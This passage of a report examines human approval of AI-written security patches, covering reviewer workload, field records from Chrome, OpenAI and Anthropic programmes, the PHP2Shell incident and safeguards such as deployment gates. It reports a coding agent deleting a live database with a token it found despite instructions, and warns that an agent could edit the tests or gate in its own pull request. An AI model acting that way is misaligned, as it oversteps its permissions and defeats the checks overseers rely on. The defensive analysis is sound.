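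Reviewers spend more time per wrong patch caught as the automatic checks improve. With the comparison of outputs added, 588 patches passed and 43 of them were wrong. The same reviewer now works 294 hours and stops about 21 of the wrong patches, or nearly 14 hours for each one. A reviewer who goes for days without finding anything wrong is also more likely to stop looking, so the catch rate may fall. Whether 14 hours is too much depends on the harm a wrong patch would do. It is worth spending to avoid exposing every customer's photos, but not to keep a settings page from breaking for an hour.

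The half-hour review time and the one-half catch rate are assumptions, but the printing company could measure both. It has 48 patches that it knows to be right or wrong, and it could give them to engineers who weren't involved in the test, without telling them how many are wrong. Six wrong patches are too few to measure the catch rate precisely, but they would be enough to identify a reviewer who approves everything.

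### When judging a patch is as hard as writing one

1Password's published cost of $2 to $3 per attempt excludes the work of confirming that a patch closes the flaw and preserves the program's intended behaviour. 1Password calls this "itself a nontrivial task". Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that AI patching needs oversight from skilled engineers who know the codebase.

Judging a patch for a complicated flaw takes nearly as much understanding as writing it, which is a serious argument against treating approval as a quick last step. The reviewer has to understand the root cause, find the other routes to it, and know what the program should do with unusual input. With the mruby flaw, for example, a reviewer could reject the guard in the virtual machine only by knowing how the compiler counts arguments, and neither the crash report nor the patch mentioned that part of the code.

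Engineers in Patch the Planet, a programme that Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI, privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web clients and servers. One flaw let a login credential be used to answer a request from the wrong site. According to Trail of Bits, the aiohttp maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours, seven of them in a single five-hour window. The maintainers already knew the code and worked so quickly that finished patches might have saved them little time.

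But many flaws are simpler. Meta's introduction to its AutoPatchBench benchmark gives the example of a function that copies text into a space for eight characters without checking the text's length. The patch copies at most seven characters and adds the marker that ends the text. A reviewer should need only minutes to read the whole function and rerun the crashing input to confirm that the overflow is gone.

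Even here, rerunning the crashing input can't show whether the patch is acceptable. The patch silently cuts longer text to seven characters, and whether that matters depends on what the text is for. Cutting a label in a log file is probably harmless. If the text is a user name, "margaret1" and "margaret2" both become "margare", and one customer might end up in the other's account.

A PoC and a short patch therefore don't guarantee an easy review. The defensive patch to PHP's `range()` was also one line long and beside the crash, but it was still wrong. Review takes little effort when the reviewer can also see, or already knows, every caller of the changed code and what the program is supposed to do.

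Pipelines can make some of the harder cases quicker to review. In its feedback to 1Password, Anthropic recommended verifying patches by running them instead of inspecting them, with experts on the code as the final reviewers. A pipeline that had tried many inputs could show the reviewer the call `range(9.9, '0')` and the error that the patched program returns. A PHP maintainer would need only seconds to say that the call should return a list, but might read the one-line patch for ten minutes without thinking of that call. This works only if the pipeline tries the right input, so someone still has to read the patch when the flaw is complicated.

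### Four field records

Several large programmes have published counts of security fixes from AI-assisted work that people reviewed.

| Programme | Who checks before a fix is merged | Published counts | What the counts leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, July 2026 | A Chrome developer | 1,072 security bugs fixed in two versions | Fixes that developers rejected |
| Patch the Planet, first week | Trail of Bits engineers, then the project's maintainers | 37 of 64 pull requests merged | How many of the 37 fixed a vulnerability |
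| OpenAI's Linux kernel run, October and November 2026 | OpenAI's researchers, then the kernel maintainers | 948 flaws, each with a patch; 61 fixed in the kernel by the end of the analysis | How many of OpenAI's patches the maintainers used |
| Project Glasswing, to 2 November 2026 | Outside firms check some of the reports; maintainers decide on the fix | 5,087 flaws reported, 629 patched | How many of the patches a model wrote |

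None of the four counts measures how many fixes later turned out to be defective, so they are much better evidence of how many fixes people can process than of whether those people caught the bad ones.

**Chrome.** Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a process in which a fixing agent writes several candidate patches and a critic agent chooses among them, with the two going back and forth as a programmer and reviewer would. Other agents write tests and make sure they run on all the systems Chrome supports, which Google says can save weeks of a developer's time. A developer then reviews the result.

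Models now write candidate fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities. Versions 149 and 150 together fixed more security bugs than the previous 23 versions combined, so a well-staffed company can keep a person in the process at high volume. Google doesn't say whether each fix got as much attention as before. Automated sorting of incoming bug reports freed an estimated several hundred hours a month. Google also watches the release branch for new crashes and regressions, so it probably knows how many fixes went wrong.

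**Patch the Planet.** The first-week merge rate works out at 58%, but most of the other pull requests were probably still waiting for a decision, not rejected. The pull requests also included new tests, scanning tools and features. A later, undated tally by Trail of Bits covers 70 codebases and lists 2,036 potential bugs, 1,357 of them confirmed. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466, and fixes for another 213 were open. About half of the confirmed bugs had neither. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, security engineers review findings before they reach maintainers, so these results are for a model working with specialists. An agent submitting patches alone would probably do worse.

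In mid-October 2026, OpenAI's researchers used an unreleased model to look for flaws in the latest Linux kernel. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), the agents suggested 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours and reproduced 1,724 of them in 30 hours. They eventually found 948 distinct flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, and wrote a patch for each. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* adds that OpenAI instructed the model to follow the style of nearby code, run static checks and look for variants of the flaw. People reviewed every exploit, patch and severity rating before anything went to the maintainers.

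This is one of the few cases with a published count of what reviewers caught. In an early run, the agents reported 200 successful exploits, but reviewers found that 20 of them used a different flaw from the one assigned. In patching, this mistake would make a correct patch for the assigned flaw appear to fail when the exploit ran again. An agent might then keep changing the wrong code until the exploit stopped. OpenAI tightened its instructions and added an automatic check for this error. A few hours of human attention can therefore improve the automatic checks on every later patch. Counting only the bad patches that reviewers stop would leave out this benefit.

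After ten days, maintainers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws in the main kernel code, another 43 had patches being staged, and 299 were being reported and discussed publicly. The 61 fixes don't give a merge rate for OpenAI's patches, because others may have found and fixed the same flaws independently. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote on 8 November that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, and added "that sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*.

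Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with its strongest models, still finds far more flaws than get patched. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) showed 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws in May, about 6%, and 629 for 5,087 by 2 November, about 12%. Although the patched share doubled, the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

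In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three reasons why maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 most serious bugs. Many were still within the usual 90 days for a fix, some patches had probably gone uncounted, and open-source maintainers were already overloaded. The first reason has since weakened, because even if all 629 known patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The true share could be lower because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

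Others doubt the data. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had been patched and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while Anthropic's own detailed ledger listed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can compare the two totals, which are best treated as approximate.

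Human approval is probably not the main cause of the gap in Glasswing's numbers. Claude Security requires a person to approve every patch, yet companies using it patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to ownership, since those companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a slower disclosure process. Glasswing's numbers are therefore weaker evidence that human approval can't keep up at a company with paid engineers than at one that works more like a volunteer project.

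### The load on maintainers

Before reviewing a patch, someone has to read the report, reproduce the flaw and decide how much it matters, and this work already takes much of the available time. The two open-source foundations estimated that evaluating each report takes one to eight hours. At that rate, the 5,087 Glasswing reports would take about 5,000 to 41,000 hours, or about 7 to 60 hours per project if spread evenly over 680 projects. A company could handle that, but it might take a volunteer every free evening for a month or more.

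Anthropic's outside firms check some of the findings before reporting them, and they confirmed 6,009 of 6,376 as real. Their definition of "real" includes duplicates and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without this check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, received five findings from Anthropic's Mythos model. Garrity reports that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

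Models also exaggerate severity. Among the Glasswing findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. When nearly every report is rated urgent, maintainers can't use the ratings to decide what to read first. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical without guidance, and that a project's own security documentation greatly reduced false alarms. Spending an afternoon writing down what the project does and doesn't treat as a vulnerability may save more time than finding a faster way to read reports.

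Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious bugs that Mythos found took two weeks to patch on average. By March 2026, Chrome had received more bug reports that year than in all of 2025, and it changed its reward programme to favour reports that add to what Google already finds itself. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* describes how curl ended its bug bounty in January 2026 to discourage poor reports. The project then moved its reports from GitHub back to HackerOne, a platform for handling vulnerability reports, because it needed to track abuse, ban people and publicly mark reports as invalid.

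Pressure from reports can also lead maintainers to change the code. SRLabs, a security consultancy, describes a change to the smart-card library OpenSC that replaced a function partly because it attracted automated warnings. One observer thought the aim was to reduce the number of reports, not to make the library safer. Such a change still needs review and can break something, so a flood of reports can create work even when nobody believes them.

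An organisation that turns on a patch-writing agent can overload its own engineers with reviews, because the agent's output is nearly unlimited and goes to the people who know the code well enough to judge it.

### What practitioners say they do

Most security practitioners who use AI tools describe something like advisory or approval mode. Kholoosi, Le and Babar surveyed 60 practitioners in 27 countries between March and May 2025 for *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of the 51 who used AI tools for vulnerabilities, 80% treated the output as recommendations that needed human review. Another 14% said the tools supplemented their existing methods without directly affecting decisions. The other 6%, or three people, used AI to automate decisions with minimal oversight.

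They checked the output in very different ways. Many compared it with official standards, ran other tools or tested it themselves. One reviewed the automatically generated pull request, ran the tests on a staging system, merged it and scanned again. Another relied on instinct: "if it makes sense to me, I trust it in some limited way". Both approaches presumably count as human review under an organisation's policy, but the second person would probably approve PHP's defensive patch.

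Kholoosi and colleagues recruited their participants on a freelancing platform, and more than half worked in cybersecurity services, so the sample may be more careful than ordinary developers. The tools were also much weaker in early 2025, and people may have become more trusting as they improved. People can also overstate how careful they are. SRLabs cites a 2026 survey by Sonar, a seller of code-checking tools, in which 96% of developers didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it.

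### What makes an approval real

Human approval protects a system only if reviewers have enough time to examine each patch. The simplest way to give them that time is to limit the agent's output to what the team can read. If the printing company's two senior engineers can carefully review ten patches a week between them, the agent should open about ten pull requests a week, starting with the most serious flaws. SRLabs similarly recommends limiting the number of findings per pull request. Managers can check approval records for patches that weren't properly reviewed, such as forty approved by one person in an hour.

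The reviewer also needs to know the code. The 2011 study is a reason not to assign patches to whoever is free, and the project's history shows who has worked on the affected files. For changes to permissions, identity or payments, SRLabs recommends a reviewer who can explain the change without relying on the tool's output. One test is to have the reviewer write a sentence about the root cause before reading the agent's explanation. This takes a few minutes and makes the reviewer less likely to accept a fluent but mistaken diagnosis.

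The patch should arrive with evidence that the reviewer can check, including:

- the PoC, with its results on the old and new code, and confirmation that it triggers the flaw in question;
- a list of the other places that call the changed code;
- the harmless inputs on which behaviour changed;
- at least one test that fails without the patch;
- what the pipeline tried to check and couldn't.

The last item is the easiest to leave out, but it helps the reviewer decide where to spend time. For example, a note that the search for variants timed out is more useful than another passed test.

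Finally, the reviewer has to be able to refuse. That power is weak if the patch merges automatically after two days of silence, if rejecting it means writing a replacement, or if the team's targets count only closed findings. An organisation can check whether reviewers use this power by counting the patches they have rejected. If its own tests suggest that one passing patch in eight is wrong and reviewers have rejected none of the last hundred, the review probably isn't stopping bad patches.

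Reviewers can be wrong to reject a patch, as the freenginx maintainers may have been when they replaced an outside patch with one that let a client crash the server. A replacement should therefore go through the same checks as the original patch, whoever writes it.

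## What waiting for approval costs, and how to weigh it against a bad patch

While a patch waits for a reviewer, the vulnerability stays open. The wait is often much longer than the review. If the photo-printing company's two engineers read ten patches a week and thirty are already in the queue, a patch that takes half an hour to read waits about three weeks. How much that delay matters depends mostly on how likely an attacker is to exploit the flaw in the meantime.

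### How quickly a fix becomes an attack

Publishing a patch shows attackers where the flaw is, because anyone can compare the code before and after an update, and the changed lines often reveal what input to send. The patch for the palette reader adds a check for more than 256 colours, so an attacker who reads it knows to build a picture that declares more than 256.

Language models have made it much faster to turn a patch into a working exploit. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a 2026 case involving React, a widely used framework for building websites. After React released several security patches, Himanshu Anand, a firewall analyst at Cloudflare, went through the code changes with a language model's help and had a working exploit within half an hour. This used to take experienced specialists days. But this is only one case, Anand has more than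 ten years of experience in security, and React's code is public and readable. Other flaws take much longer to exploit.

At least one attacker has tried to automate the whole process. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google's threat researchers found an exposed server running a tool called exploit_agent. The tool compares popular web applications before and after a patch announcement, looks for the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it, with no person involved. The server also held data stolen from victims. Google did not say how many victims there were or, as NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out, establish that an exploit written by the tool had led to the theft. The find therefore doesn't show how often such attacks work.

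The time between a fix and the first attacks varies widely:

| Flaw | Disclosure or fix | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Magento, software for online shops | 9 September 2025 | A sharp rise after a PoC became public 43 days later |
| "Dirty Frag", in the Linux kernel | Spring 2026, before any distribution had a patch | Within 24 hours |
| "wp2shell", in WordPress | 17 July 2026 | After 90 minutes |
| PaperCut, software for print servers | August 2026 | After four days, a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations |
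| "PHP2Shell", in PHP | 21 October 2026 | One attempt four days before the fix, break-ins within days after it |

The Magento dates come from Akamai (2025), the WordPress interval from UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*, and the PaperCut campaign from TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* (2026). The rows mix first attempts with successful campaigns, so averaging them would be misleading. People wrote about these flaws because attacks followed. Attackers never use most published flaws, so a typical patch is less urgent than it looks from the table.

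The time defenders take to patch varies just as much. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that WordPress's developers turned on forced automatic updates for affected versions on the day of the release, rather than wait for site owners. US federal agencies had until 24 July, a week after the fix, to deal with the same flaw, according to the hosting company Falcon Internet. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that the scanning company Censys found more than half of the 50 million servers exposed to PHP2Shell still unpatched about four weeks after the fix.

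### Before and after the fix is public

Most of these intervals start when a fix or a description of the flaw becomes public. An agent's patch to the printing company's private code reveals nothing to outsiders, so an attacker would have to find the flaw independently. A volunteer maintainer who takes a week to approve a patch privately also reveals nothing during that week. The danger rises when the maintainer merges the patch into a public repository, because attackers can then learn about the flaw from the fix before users install the new version. An open-source project that has to choose where to save time should therefore shorten the gap between merge and release, and keep the review before the merge.

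However, flaws don't stay secret for as long as they used to. Anand reported a flaw that let anyone check out of an online shop without paying, and learned he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. The researcher who found Dirty Frag had agreed to a five-day embargo with the Linux distributions so they could prepare patches together, but other people independently found and published the same class of flaw within hours. Attackers are also using more flaws that have no fix yet. Google counted 22 of these in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025.

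### PHP2Shell, October 2026

PHP2Shell is the nickname of two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. If a request ran out of memory or failed at the wrong moment, PHP could use half-built or discarded data. An attacker who deliberately caused such a failure could read the server's memory or run code on it without a password.

The PHP team had known about the underlying memory problem for two years. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), the team was not concerned about the problem at first, and debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. Caution was only one reason for the delay, because the PHP Foundation also has few staff, with one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif found a way to exploit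 the problem with help from an AI model, and researchers at another company, Wiz, found it independently the same month.

The PHP team planned to release the fix and the details together. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* gives the timeline in UTC. At about 15:00 on 20 October, the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online without technical details. PHP brought its release forward by a day, to 14:00 on 21 October. At about 20:00 on 20 October, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. Tools named after the flaws began scanning the internet at 03:59 on 21 October. At 07:41 a software supplier, Chainguard, published copies of PHP that contained the fix, more than six hours before the official release. By 14:00, scans with these tools had come from more than 100 internet addresses.

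For those hours most operators had nothing to install. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that couldn't patch to take their systems offline, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution. Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its guidance. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) listed settings that would reduce exposure but described only the update as a complete solution.

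Some large hosting companies installed the fix within hours of its release. Webglobe, a Czech host, updated the supported versions on 1,200 servers in about three hours, according to its technology chief in Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*, a sponsored article. OVHcloud's *php2shell* describes patching more than 6 million websites on 5,000 servers. Its engineers wrote their own fixes for PHP 5.3 to 7.3, which the PHP project no longer maintains. They tested everything and reviewed it twice before deployment. Both accounts were meant to reassure customers, and neither company says how many of its fixes went wrong. Even so, OVHcloud's account shows that review need not take days when people drop other work to do it.

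Patching in a hurry also caused problems. Webglobe had to restart services, which briefly interrupted its customers' sites, and it temporarily left out a little-used extension from one old PHP version to avoid delaying the update. OVHcloud warned developers that a script that exceeds its memory limit now stops immediately, without running its clean-up code. Owners of old sites faced a larger risk if they upgraded to a current version of PHP, because newer versions can break themes and plugins. *php2shell PHP Flaw* (2026), a post by a hosting company, recommends applying the security fix to the version a site already runs instead.

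Approval queues probably explain little of the slow patching elsewhere. Nearly 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026), and an automatic updater can't install a fix that nobody has packaged for the installed version.

### The attacks that followed

By 26 October, five days after the fix, nobody had reported mass exploitation. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reported that day that the first confirmed successful attack was against decoy servers run by a security researcher. Hundreds of exploits that did not work had appeared online.

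An exploit built for one server rarely worked on another, because it depended on the exact build of PHP and how the program was laid out in memory. In Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, a researcher gave five AI models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to a different server, an isolated copy of a realistic wiki. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours for $100, and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six hours for $131. Three open-weight models failed after more than 18 hours each. Attackers who can use only open models may therefore have been unable to exploit the flaws, though the test covered one target and one attempt per model. The results also suggest that Anand's 30 minutes is at the fast end of a wide range.

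TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) reports that attackers who began probing on 23 October broke into 25 servers, mainly through Palo Alto Networks firewalls. Some of the servers belonged to organisations linked to the US government. The attack took less than 15 minutes per device. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a separate set of attacks on Check Point's security gateways, which dates back to 30 October and included destructive tools. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro still described millions of attempts and only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

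People who think the alarm was exaggerated can cite that handful, but many operators patched or closed their sites before attackers had a working exploit, and nobody can tell how many break-ins that prevented. The two sides also mean different things by risk. The danger turned out to be small for an average website, but a week's delay was dangerous for a firewall whose administration page anyone on the internet could reach.

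The PHP team handled a third, related flaw differently. The flaw, disclosed on 23 October, could let an attacker run code, but only with an unusual combination of settings and application code. The team suggested changing one setting in the meantime and left the fix to the regular release on 19 November. It accepted the wait of nearly four weeks because few servers were likely to be vulnerable.

### How much good practice protects

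CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It said good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

The Palo Alto break-ins fit this view because they started from administration pages that should not have been open to the internet. An operator that closes such pages, and separates its systems so that one break-in doesn't reach everything, lowers the chance of an attack and the damage from one. Waiting longer for a reviewer is then less risky. But good practice also includes installing updates promptly, so the agency's statement doesn't justify slow approvals. Exploiting vulnerabilities has overtaken stolen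 passwords as attackers' most common way in, according to Verizon figures cited in ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*.

### A simple comparison

An operator can set the cost of waiting against the cost of a bad patch with a short calculation. The one below is an invented illustration, not a published method, and its inputs are assumptions. Applying a patch at once saves some days of exposure and the cost of the review. In return, more bad patches go live. Skipping review pays when:

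r × L × D + c > (a − h) × B

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example | How well an operator can know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | Chance per day that an attacker exploits the flaw | 0.1% or 0.01% | Poorly |
| L | Loss if that happens | $2 million | Roughly |
| D | Days that skipping review saves | 5 | Well, from the dates in its own queue |
| c | Cost of the review | $500 | Well |
| a | Share of patches that are bad without review | 20% | Roughly, by testing on past flaws |
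| h | Share that are bad after review | 5% | Poorly, unless it tests its reviewers |
| B | Cost of a bad patch | $50,000 | Roughly, from past outages |

If each day of waiting carries a 0.1% chance of a $2 million loss, a five-day wait has an expected cost of about $10,000, and the $500 review brings the total to $10,500. Without review, an extra 15 patches in every 100 are bad, and at $50,000 each they add an expected $7,500 per patch, so skipping review is cheaper. If the daily chance is 0.01%, waiting for review costs $1,500 and skipping it still costs $7,500, so the company should wait for the reviewer. The two options cost the same at 0.07% a day.

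The 20% matches the rate for the best agents in Team Atlanta's test. The 5% holds only if reviewers stop three of every four bad patches, and nobody has shown that they do.

### Patches that leave the flaw open

The formula assumes that every patch applied early saves five days of exposure, but a patch that leaves the flaw open saves none. If 12 of the 20 bad patches in every 100 leave the flaw open and 8 break something else, roughly the balance of errors that Team Atlanta found, only 88 of the 100 shorten the exposure. At 0.1% a day, the left side drops from $10,500 to $9,300, which is still more than $7,500, and the break-even chance rises to about 0.08% a day.

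False reassurance matters more. Once a patch is live, people believe the flaw is gone and may remove any temporary protection they had put in place. If the patch doesn't work, the flaw stays open until someone notices, which took the plexus-utils maintainers more than nine years.

For 100 patches, skipping review saves five days of exposure on each of the 88 that close the flaw, or 440 days in total. If reviewers catch three in four bad patches, they would stop 9 of the 12 that leave the flaw open. If, without review, each of those 9 flaws stays open at least 49 days past the date when review would have finished, skipping review adds more exposure than it saves. A higher chance of attack doesn't change this, because it makes each day saved and each day added riskier in the same proportion.

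The dollar comparison is stricter. Because the extra exposure is now counted separately, the $50,000 should apply only to patches that break something. Skipping review lets through 6 more of those per 100, which adds an average of $3,000 per patch. At 0.1% a day, skipping review then saves money only if the company discovers a failed fix within about 35 days of when the review would have ended.

These figures assume that the chance of attack is the same every day. If attackers lose interest in a flaw after the first week, the later days add less risk, and the company has longer to find its mistake. The figures also leave out the time needed to replace a patch that a reviewer rejects. Including it would make review look a little worse.

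Updates can give false reassurance too. Falcon Internet notes that WordPress's forced updates can fail silently, so an owner who has read about them may wrongly assume the site is safe. ITPro reports that during PHP2Shell, version numbers were unreliable and external scans produced both false positives and false negatives. Even a correct patch doesn't remove an attacker who got in first, so a server that was exposed for days may need an investigation as well as an update.

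### Reading the patch sooner, or afterwards

Besides approving patches after five days or applying them unread, a team can review urgent ones sooner. If an engineer reads an urgent patch within half a day, waiting costs only $1,000 in expected losses at a 0.1% daily chance of attack, even before any of the corrections. Adding the $500 review brings the total to $1,500, far less than the $7,500 expected cost of the extra bad patches. By the simple formula, review is worthwhile at that chance of attack if it happens within three and a half days. Reviewing patches for dangerous flaws first may therefore be better than applying patches automatically.

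The company could also apply the patch at once and have an engineer review it within the same five days. The engineer would then find most of the failed fixes about as soon as a prior review would have, which removes most of the false reassurance. The company still pays for the review, so the gain at a chance of 0.1% a day is $8,800, against $3,000 for the extra breakage. The gain exceeds the breakage cost at any chance above about 0.03% a day. This depends on the engineer reading a live patch as carefully as a waiting one, and on the company being able to undo the damage from a bad patch.

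### The chance of attack

The least certain input is the daily chance of exploitation, and a tenfold error in it can change the answer. One public source, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the chance that attackers will use a given flaw within 30 days. GCVE's database entry *CVE-2025-6491* (2025), for a flaw in a PHP extension, lists a score of 1.1% on 11 November 2026, higher than about two-thirds of all scores. Spread evenly over 30 days, that is about 0.04% a day, just below the break-even chance in the example. But the score covers exploitation anywhere in the world, so the chance for a single company should be lower.

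PHP2Shell gives another rough estimate of the risk. If a thousand breaches went unnoticed for each of the 25 servers reported as breached, about 25,000 of the more than 50 million exposed servers would have been breached over four weeks. That is at most 0.05%, or less than 0.002% a day, which is still well below break-even for an agent's patch with a 20% error rate. But the average is a poor guide here because the attackers mainly targeted firewalls. The operator of a firewall with an open administration page should have assumed a risk many times higher.

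Most bad patches take a few hours of work to fix, but one that corrupts years of customer orders might cost millions. A company's last ten outages probably include no such case, so their average may understate the expected loss.

### Why the answer differs by class of flaw

Changing one assumption at a time in the simple formula gives these break-even chances:

| Change to the example | Skipping review pays above |
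|---|---|
| None | 0.07% a day |
| Reviewers stop only half of the bad patches | 0.045% a day |
| A reviewer reads the patch within half a day | 0.7% a day |
| Exploitation would cost $200,000 | 0.7% a day |
| A bad patch would cost $500,000 | 0.75% a day |
| 2% of patches are bad without review and 1% with it | Any chance at all |

The last row resembles a supplier's update to widely used software, which the supplier has reviewed and other people are already running. Review prevents so few failures here that it costs as much as it saves even with no attackers, so any risk of attack favours automatic installation. If PHP2Shell had affected the printing company's own server, the company should have installed the official fix without waiting for a meeting, but it should not have let an agent apply its own patch to PHP without approval.

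When an agent writes its own patches, the class of flaw affects both the chance of an attack and the chance that the patch is wrong. Memory errors such as PHP2Shell can be hard to exploit because attackers may have to adapt the exploit to each target, so waiting a day for approval is often safe. Applying these patches automatically is also less likely to go wrong, because a pipeline can test much of the repair with a sanitizer and a search for variants.

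A missing permission check is nearly the opposite case. If changing a number in a web address opens another customer's photos, an attacker needs no special skill and the exploit works every time. The patch is also hard to test, because it depends on who the company meant to let in. Since delay and a bad patch can both do serious harm, the company's money is best spent on having someone who knows the access rules review the patch that day. If the flaw is in an internal tool that only a few employees can reach, an attack is unlikely enough that the patch can wait its turn for review.

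## Applying patches without prior approval

Some wrong patches pass every check, so the safeguards in bounded autonomous mode limit what such a patch can affect and make it quick to notice and undo. Most of these safeguards come from ordinary software operations and predate language models.

### A written list of permitted changes

The organisation first lists the changes the agent may make alone, and a person must approve all others. A useful entry includes the kind of change, the machines it may affect and a size limit. The photo-printing company might let its agent install the image library's official updates on the thumbnail servers, disable a picture format there, and add bounds checks of up to 20 lines to the thumbnail code. Changes to the order database, the login system and photo access rules would still need approval.

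*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a control system that repairs slow services on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. The model can request only four actions: start one more copy of a service, give a service up to a tenth of a processor more, move one copy off a crowded machine, or go back to the previous version of a program. It can't write its own commands. The system isn't built for security, but the same design would suit a patching agent.

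The need for approval can also depend on whether the company can undo the change. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for responding to attacks, lets the agent cut off a live session or isolate an email by itself, but a person must authorise wiping data or destroying a credential. Before each action, the agent must also supply a script to reverse it.

The kind of change also affects how often the agent is right. *A Zero-Touch Vulnerability Remediation Framework* (2026) tested GPT-family models on 350 vulnerability scanner findings from one company's network between October and December 2025. Two experts compared each recommendation with what the company's security team had done. The best model was right on 89% of software upgrades, 81% of configuration changes, 71% of network-level mitigations and 54% of workarounds. The last two groups had fewer than 30 cases each, so their figures are rough.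 The models only recommended known fixes, so none of the figures cover code repair.

### Credentials, and the PocketOS deletion

A list of permitted actions does not protect a system if the agent can reach a password that allows more than the list does. This happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the company's founder was using the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing. The agent deleted the live database and the backups stored with it. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

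The agent had explicit instructions not to take destructive actions, according to *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mondoo. It took destructive action anyway, using an access token it found in a file on the founder's machine. Railway, which hosted the database, offers tokens limited to a single project, but this one covered the whole account, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own description of the incident.

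Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but its API, the interface that programs use, deleted data immediately. Another customer had lost a database through the API on 13 April. An employee replied in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's help forum, that the 48-hour window covered only the website. Railway has since extended the window to the API. It also recovered the PocketOS data, as Tom's Hardware reported, so accounts that list it as lost are out of date.

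PocketOS's agent wasn't patching anything, but a patching agent on the same machine could have found the same token. The opinion piece in TechRadar recommends never giving production credentials to an agent that works on staging. That would not have been enough, because the agent found this token on its own. The company also has to run the agent somewhere that holds no credentials except the agent's own.

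Those credentials should be narrow and expire soon. The printing company's deployment system could issue one that only allows replacing a single program on the thumbnail servers and expires after four hours. The expiry limits what a thief can do with a credential found a week later. It would have made little difference to a deletion that took nine seconds, so the narrow scope matters more.

### Keeping the agent apart from the gate

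A separate program, the gate, should decide whether a patch goes live, not the agent that wrote it. Only the gate should hold the deployment credentials. In Habibi and Leon-Garcia's system, the model fills in a request in a fixed format, and ordinary code checks it against the list, the size limits and the state of the cluster, using fixed rules that stay the same when the model changes. The gate allowed 77 of 78 recorded model requests and refused the other, which asked for three extra copies of a service when the limit was one. In a separate test, it refused all the malformed and forbidden requests.

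These results show that the gate can detect a forbidden request, but not that it can detect a bad patch, since a semantically incorrect patch of 15 lines in the right directory would satisfy every rule. The gate therefore has to run the build, the tests and the PoC itself, on a clean copy, instead of accepting the agent's report that they passed. The agent also must not be able to edit the list, the tests or the gate's configuration. In many repositories these files are stored beside the code, so an agent could change them in the same pull request as the patch.

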